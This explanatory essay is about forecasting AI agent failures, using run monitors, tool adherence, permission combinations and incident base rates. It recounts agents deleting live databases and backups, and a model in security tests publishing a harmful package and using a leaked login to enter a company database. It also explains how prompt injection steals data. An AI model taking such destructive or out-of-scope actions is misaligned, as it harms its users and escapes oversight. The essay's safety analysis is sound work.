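The rise from 0.517 to 0.653 in the Llama runs suggests that signs of trouble appear as a run proceeds. Short runs drop out of the later measurements, and this change in the mix of runs could have produced the rise. But when the researchers followed only runs that lasted at least ten steps, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten. The signal came later and was weaker in the Qwen3-Coder runs, where Srinivasan and colleagues measured 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going.

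Weaker models may also fail in more recognisable ways. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC of predictors monitoring it. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These individual figures are rough, since each model had only about 59 same-unit pairs, but the Llama runs show the same tendency, with an AUROC after ten steps of 0.636 for the smallest model and 0.569 for the largest. If this holds generally, monitors will become less informative as developers switch to better models, though they could remain worthwhile for small models that companies use because they are cheap.

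Some published results make early detection of failures look easier than it is. A common method is to test a monitor on the first quarter of each run. The length of that quarter reveals the run's total length, which isn't known while a run is in progress. One monitor scored 0.63 with this method, but only 0.57 when given a similar amount of each run up to a fixed step. A predictor that used only the run's final length scored 0.61.

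### What a warning is worth

A monitor that is better than chance may still be too inaccurate to act on, because it may stop runs that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many tasks the agent solved. They created artificial monitors with different levels of accuracy, which could stop a run after five steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens, stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84. With 5 million, the AUROC had to reach about 0.93. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In the Qwen3-Coder data, even a perfect monitor made no improvement with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens.

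These thresholds are relative to a policy that already uses its tokens on the tasks most likely to succeed, which leaves fewer failures to cut short. The refund assistant can't choose its customers like that, so its threshold might be lower. But the one real monitor the researchers tried without such a policy did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Choosing tasks well helped much more. With 2 million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks when the policy used another model's results to choose them, compared with 53 when it took them in turn.

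A doubtful run can also be stopped and started again. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed this option too, interrupting runs after 20,000 tokens and setting a shared token limit for both attempts. Letting the original run continue was better in 216 of 224 combinations of settings. With SWE-agent and a limit of 75,000 tokens, uninterrupted runs solved 28.7% of tasks, compared with 20.7% when the monitor restarted the less promising half. A new attempt has to explore the code again with fewer tokens left.

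Restarts can work better if they keep what the agent has already done. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises no alarm in the first 20 steps and passes useful edits on to the next attempt. The monitor increased one model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms gave 66.8%, so nearly all of the gain depended on keeping the edits.

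The timing of an intervention also matters. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), fresh attempts from well-chosen restart points succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing the run. But the researchers chose those points using measured chances of success, which a live monitor doesn't have, and a fixed restart at step 10 made results worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect prediction would add at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent in the middle of a run also has drawbacks.

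In repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 53% of the variation in outcomes to the difficulty of the problem and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same problem. Many failures were therefore due to chance, and a second attempt could have succeeded. A monitor that identified these failures would be useful, but the monitors failed to do so.

### Straying from the usual tools

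The most promising structural signal within a task is which tools an agent uses, rather than how many steps it takes. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied 22 models that each attempted 108 office, web and programming tasks three times. In 515 cases, a model succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools in both the list and the run, divided by the number in either. Suppose the listed tools for a lost parcel are find_customer, read_order, track_parcel and issue_refund. A run that skips track_parcel but calls the other three and search_policy shares three tools with the list, out of five in total, so its adherence is 3/5, or 0.6.

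On average, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same task by the same model. The difference was still 0.053 after Lee accounted for run length, so adherence doesn't just reflect the number of steps. The difference is modest, and successful runs adhered more closely than failed ones in about 60% of cases.

Lee argues that straying from the usual path causes failure, and finds that one unusual tool call makes the next 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual. But low adherence to the usual path can also be a result of failure. In Lee's example, the usual tools include one that writes a file, which the task requires. A failed run matched the successful one for five steps, then tried a different way of fetching the data and made 32 more calls without writing the file. Its adherence was low partly because it never reached the end of the task. Lee acknowledges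 that something else about a run could affect both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment to steer some runs back to the usual tools.

Like the other signals, adherence is weak as an early warning. It did not differ significantly between successful and failed runs in the first half, and three quarters of the way through the gap was only 0.015. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at that point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but this was not tested on live runs. The estimate assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do, and it covers only tasks on which the model was already known to have mixed results. Restarting at that point also requires knowing when a run is three quarters finished.

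The measure needs several earlier successes at the same task, so it can't help with a new task. An assistant that handles lost parcels every day would soon have enough successes. Its developer could check adherence just before the assistant calls issue_refund, and send the customer's case to a person if the assistant had skipped track_parcel. Checking at that point doesn't require knowing how long the run will be.

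## Permissions and incidents in deployed agents

Step counts and tool choices may be signs that a run is going wrong, while permissions mostly determine how much harm a wrong action can do. Suppose the refund assistant confuses two order numbers in one run out of a thousand, whatever its permissions. If it can only read orders, a customer gets wrong information about a parcel. If it can issue refunds, the shop loses the price of an order. If its developer gave it a login that controls the whole order database, a mistaken command could erase years of records.

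The expected loss is a product of three factors:

```
expected loss = runs × P(mistake in a run) × average damage per mistake
```

Permissions mainly affect the last factor, while the model, its instructions and the difficulty of the task mainly affect the second. A permission can turn a harmless mistake into a harmful one, so an agent with more permissions can have more incidents without making more mistakes. Permissions can also affect the second factor, because new permissions tend to come as new tools, and some models perform worse when they have tools they don't need.

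### Combinations of permissions

Counting permissions gives each one equal weight, which misjudges the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The attack works because a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from those in an email or on a web page. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who had already coined the term "prompt injection", named the dangerous combination mentioned earlier: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker's text can get it to fetch private data and send it to the attacker, but the theft fails if any one is missing.

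Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person should approve its actions, or they should pass some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions such as deleting a file, so the rule also covers attacks that do damage without stealing anything.

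The count and the rule can disagree completely, as they do for these invented agents.

| Invented agent | Permissions | A | B | C | May run unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that reads only text by colleagues | 20 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher that fills in forms on public websites | 12 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refund assistant | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail assistant with full use of one mailbox | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

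Willison gives the real example of GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol. It let an agent read public issues that anyone could write, read private repositories, and publish changes. A developer counting connected servers would have counted only one, even though it gave the agent all three abilities.

The evidence for the trifecta is a list of cases. Willison names 17 products and features, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, that had this weakness. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the path through which data could leave. These fixes support the explanation of how the attack works, since removing one of the three properties was usually enough to stop it. But the list is little evidence of how often attackers succeed, because it contains only products with the weakness, and there is no matching list of agents that have all three properties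 and have never leaked anything. The 30 posts Willison has since collected under the same label don't provide a rate either.

Meta's rule rests on the same reasoning. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it doesn't compare incident rates between agents that follow the rule and agents that break it. It acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule is not enough to protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule allows a coding agent to change live systems with little human involvement if filters keep untrusted text away from it. That design resembles the agents in two of the best-known incidents of 2026.

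### What the counts would have said beforehand

The first incident involved Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers and databases from a written description. It keeps a "state file" that lists what it has built. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes moving a website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026 using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent advised keeping the site separate from an existing course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

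The state file was on an old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied over an archive that contained the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which restored the old state file, and then ran the command that destroys everything listed in it. The command deleted the live platform, the database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

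In April 2026, an agent working for a small company called PocketOS deleted a live database and its backups with a single call to the company's hosting provider. The deletion took 9 seconds, according to lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. petermccannstrain's *Tools Give Models Hands* reports that the agent's key worked across the whole account and that the deletion took effect immediately. It also compares the case with a July 2025 deletion involving Replit, a coding platform.

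The third case comes from security tests, but it affected real companies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents, covering seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, and fifteen outside machines installed it. One of those machines leaked a login, which the model used to enter a company's database.

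| | Course platform | PocketOS | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | One command, about an hour into the work | One call | 1,881 actions |
| Permissions on paper | Control of one cloud setup | One key | No internet access |
| What the agent could reach | All the live systems in the setup | The whole hosting account | The open internet |
| Meta's rule | Apparently satisfied | Apparently satisfied | Apparently satisfied |

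A tool count would not have helped predict the first two incidents. Both involved widely used coding agents, so the count would have been about the same for many users who had no incident. The agents had few permissions, and the scope of each permission mattered more than the number. Both agents would probably have satisfied Meta's rule, because nothing in either account suggests that text from a stranger played a part. Claude Mythos 5 would probably have satisfied it even with internet access, since the test gave the model no private data.

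In the security test, the permission count was wrong. A developer who reads permissions from a design document will miss a connection that someone left open by accident. In a separate incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the count would have been right because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

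A step limit would have made a difference in only one of the three cases. Claude Mythos 5 decided on its plan within the first 70 actions but published the package only after about 1,400, so a limit of 1,000 would have stopped it before publication. One would have to compare the run with harmless runs of the same tests to tell whether its length was also a warning sign.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments give the clearest evidence that permissions don't determine how often an agent misbehaves, because a permission count would have been the same throughout. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models in the same kind of environment. Anthropic also replayed the original run from points near the model's harmful actions, with and without a reminder that only the named systems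 were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. These are simulations, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

Permissions can also be scored instead of counted. petermccannstrain rates every tool from 0 to 3 on scope (how much a wrong call can affect), reversibility (how hard it is to undo) and observability (how late anyone notices). If a tool's highest score is 3, the agent may not use it unattended. If it is 2, a person must approve each use. Using the highest score seems sensible, since an average could obscure an irreversible action that scores 0 on the other two measures. The Terraform command scores 3 on all three.

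However, petermccannstrain chose that example already knowing the outcome. Under the same rules, sending email scores 3 for scope, because one call can reach a whole customer list, and 2 for reversibility. Even if the refund assistant could email only one customer at a time, the reversibility score would still be 2, and a person would have to approve every reply. A test on agents that had no incident might well show that the score flags most of them.

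### Attack surfaces and vulnerable files

Long before these incidents, Manadhata and Wing (2005) proposed a measure similar to a permission count for ordinary software in *An Attack Surface Metric*. It uses a system's methods, channels and data to measure how open the system is to attack. For the refund assistant, these would roughly correspond to the tools it can call, its connections to other services, and the messages it reads. The metric compares versions of the same system, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different ones. But it can forecast security problems only if a larger attack surface makes a successful attack more likely, which Manadhata and Wing present as an intuition.

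Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested how well conventional metrics predict vulnerabilities in Windows Vista. Vista had more than 40 million lines of code but only 66 publicly reported vulnerabilities by April 2009. Across Vista's binaries (compiled program files), the number of edits had the highest rank correlation with vulnerabilities, at 0.29. Lines of code and total cyclomatic complexity both had correlations of 0.28.

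They then fitted models to two thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The best median precision was 0.67, so two out of three warnings were right. The best median recall was only about 0.2, which means the models missed about four out of five vulnerable binaries.

A model that used the identity of the other binaries each one depended on did better at finding vulnerable binaries, with a median recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.60. The bare number of direct dependencies had a correlation of only 0.17. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that dependencies reveal what a program does, and that programs which connect to the internet are more likely to have vulnerabilities. This is probably the best precedent for caring about which permissions an agent has rather than how many. (Some of the improvement may come from the statistical method, which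 also differed.)

In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues got much higher recall on the Firefox browser and a version of the Linux kernel with models that combined complexity, past changes and developer activity. The models found over 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged less than 25% of the others, but precision was below 5% because fewer than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable. If 14 of 1,000 files were vulnerable, such a model would find about 11 of them and wrongly flag nearly 250 other files.

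Metrics can differ significantly between vulnerable and other files without giving a usable warning. At least 24 of the 28 metrics did so in both projects, but for one set of Firefox releases, the combined model flagged 2,640 of about 11,000 files. At a day per file, one engineer would need more than seven years to inspect them.

Complexity metrics were the weakest of the three kinds. In 100 trials on the Linux kernel, models that used only complexity metrics never met the researchers' standard of at least 70% recall with no more than 25% false alarms. They also reduced the code to inspect by only 7% compared with choosing files at random, while the other models reduced it by more than 28%.

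Records of use can be more helpful. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) estimated the attack surface of Windows 8 from the code involved in users' crashes. The method selected 48.4% of the binaries, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. This was only about twice the average concentration, so selection was weak evidence that a binary was vulnerable. The method was more useful for ruling binaries out, because those it left out contained just 5.4% of the known vulnerabilities. Popularity may explain part of this result, since code that many people run tends to produce more crashes and attract more attackers.

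Security researchers have also used the permissions that Android apps request as a sign of malware, but this doesn't transfer well to agents. The author of a malicious app requests access in order to abuse it, so the request can reveal intent. The developer of a refund assistant has no such intent, and a long list of permissions may only mean that the assistant handles many tasks.

### Incidents without a denominator

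Most accounts of agent incidents don't record how many runs the agent made, so the incident rate can't be calculated. An agent with 10 incidents in 100,000 runs has a rate of 0.01%, while one with 3 incidents in 10,000 runs has fewer incidents but three times the rate, 0.03%. Even these rates are rough because the incident counts are so small. The 95% intervals run from about 0.005% to 0.018% for the first agent and from 0.006% to 0.088% for the second, so the first could have the higher true rate. Even an agent with no incidents in 1,000 runs could have a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

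Exposure can also make permission count look like a good predictor when permissions don't affect the risk per run. Suppose an agent with 20 permissions runs 100,000 times a year, an agent with 5 permissions runs 10,000 times, and both average one incident per 10,000 runs. The agent with 20 permissions will average ten incidents a year and the other will average one. Researchers who ignored usage would conclude that permissions are dangerous, although they make no difference per run. Usage would be the confounder, much as size was for classes of code. A company that only wants to predict which of its agents will have an incident this year could still use the permission count, but counting runs would work better.

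The incident rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. After discovering a fourth incident among transcripts that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and the rate among those is one in 1.3 million. The rate from the first search is probably the most useful for judging similar tests, but it would greatly exaggerate the risk in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything.

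The AI Incident Database has entries for the Replit and Grigorev cases but, like Willison's list, leaves out agents that had no incident. In surveys of deployed agents, Pan and colleagues recorded how many steps agents take before a person intervenes, and Stein recorded what public tools can do, but neither survey links its data to incidents. petermccannstrain acknowledges that there is no industry-wide figure for losses.

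Recorded causes can also be unreliable. petermccannstrain writes that the agent destroyed the course platform because the state file was missing. Grigorev himself says the command became dangerous when the file was back in place, because until then Terraform was tracking only the duplicates. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which started the trouble, but it omits the later steps.

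Even a first-hand explanation of an incident can change. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company had concluded that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness also played a part. A researcher sorting incidents by cause could have classified these three differently in July and September.

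A case-control study, a design common in medicine, could test permission counts without a record of every run. Researchers would compare agents that had an incident with similar agents that did not. Suppose 24 of 40 agents with incidents had an account-wide key, compared with 8 of 40 agents without incidents. The odds of having such a key would be 24 to 16 in the first group and 8 to 32 in the second, a ratio of six. For rare incidents, this is close to the ratio of the risks. The researchers would have to match the two groups on the number of runs, or the result could again reflect usage. They would also need to know what each agent could reach at the time, which an incident report may not record.

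### A flag that is usually wrong

Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, and 20 of them will have an incident this year. A flag based on permissions marks 80% of those 20 (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other systems unmarked (its specificity).

| | Will have an incident | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

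Only 16 of the 114 flagged systems, or 14%, have an incident, which is far too few to justify shutting down all 114. But a flagged system is still seven times as likely to have an incident as the average system, and about 31 times as likely as an unflagged one.

The flag's value depends on how the company uses it. For example, a security review might cost $2,000 and prevent half the incidents in the systems it covers.

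| Systems reviewed | Cost | Incidents prevented | Cost per incident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 114 flagged | $228,000 | 8 | $28,500 |
| The other 886 | $1,772,000 | 2 | $886,000 |

If the average incident costs less than $28,500, no reviews are worthwhile. If it costs more than $886,000, the company should review everything and can ignore the flag. Between those figures, the company can use the flag to decide where to stop reviewing.

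Some precautions cost so little that they are worth taking without a forecast of failure. A separate setup for the new website would have cost Grigorev a few dollars a month. Grigorev has since added deletion protection and backups outside Terraform's control, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. These measures limit the damage from mistakes whether or not anyone predicted them.

The 80% and 90% are also optimistic. If the flag gave false alarms on a quarter of the harmless systems, close to the worst rate that Shin and colleagues report for their combined models, it would mark 261 systems, of which about 6% would have an incident. A combination rule could do even worse as a forecast. If 600 of the 1,000 systems had all three of Meta's properties, including all 20 that will have an incident, the rule would catch all 20, but they would be only about 3% of the systems it marked.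 The rule would still be useful for design, because removing one of the properties it identifies blocks a whole class of attack, whether or not anyone was going to try it.

To measure the true sensitivity and specificity of a permission flag, a company would have to record what each of its agents can access at the start of a year, then track every agent through that year, including those that never have an incident.
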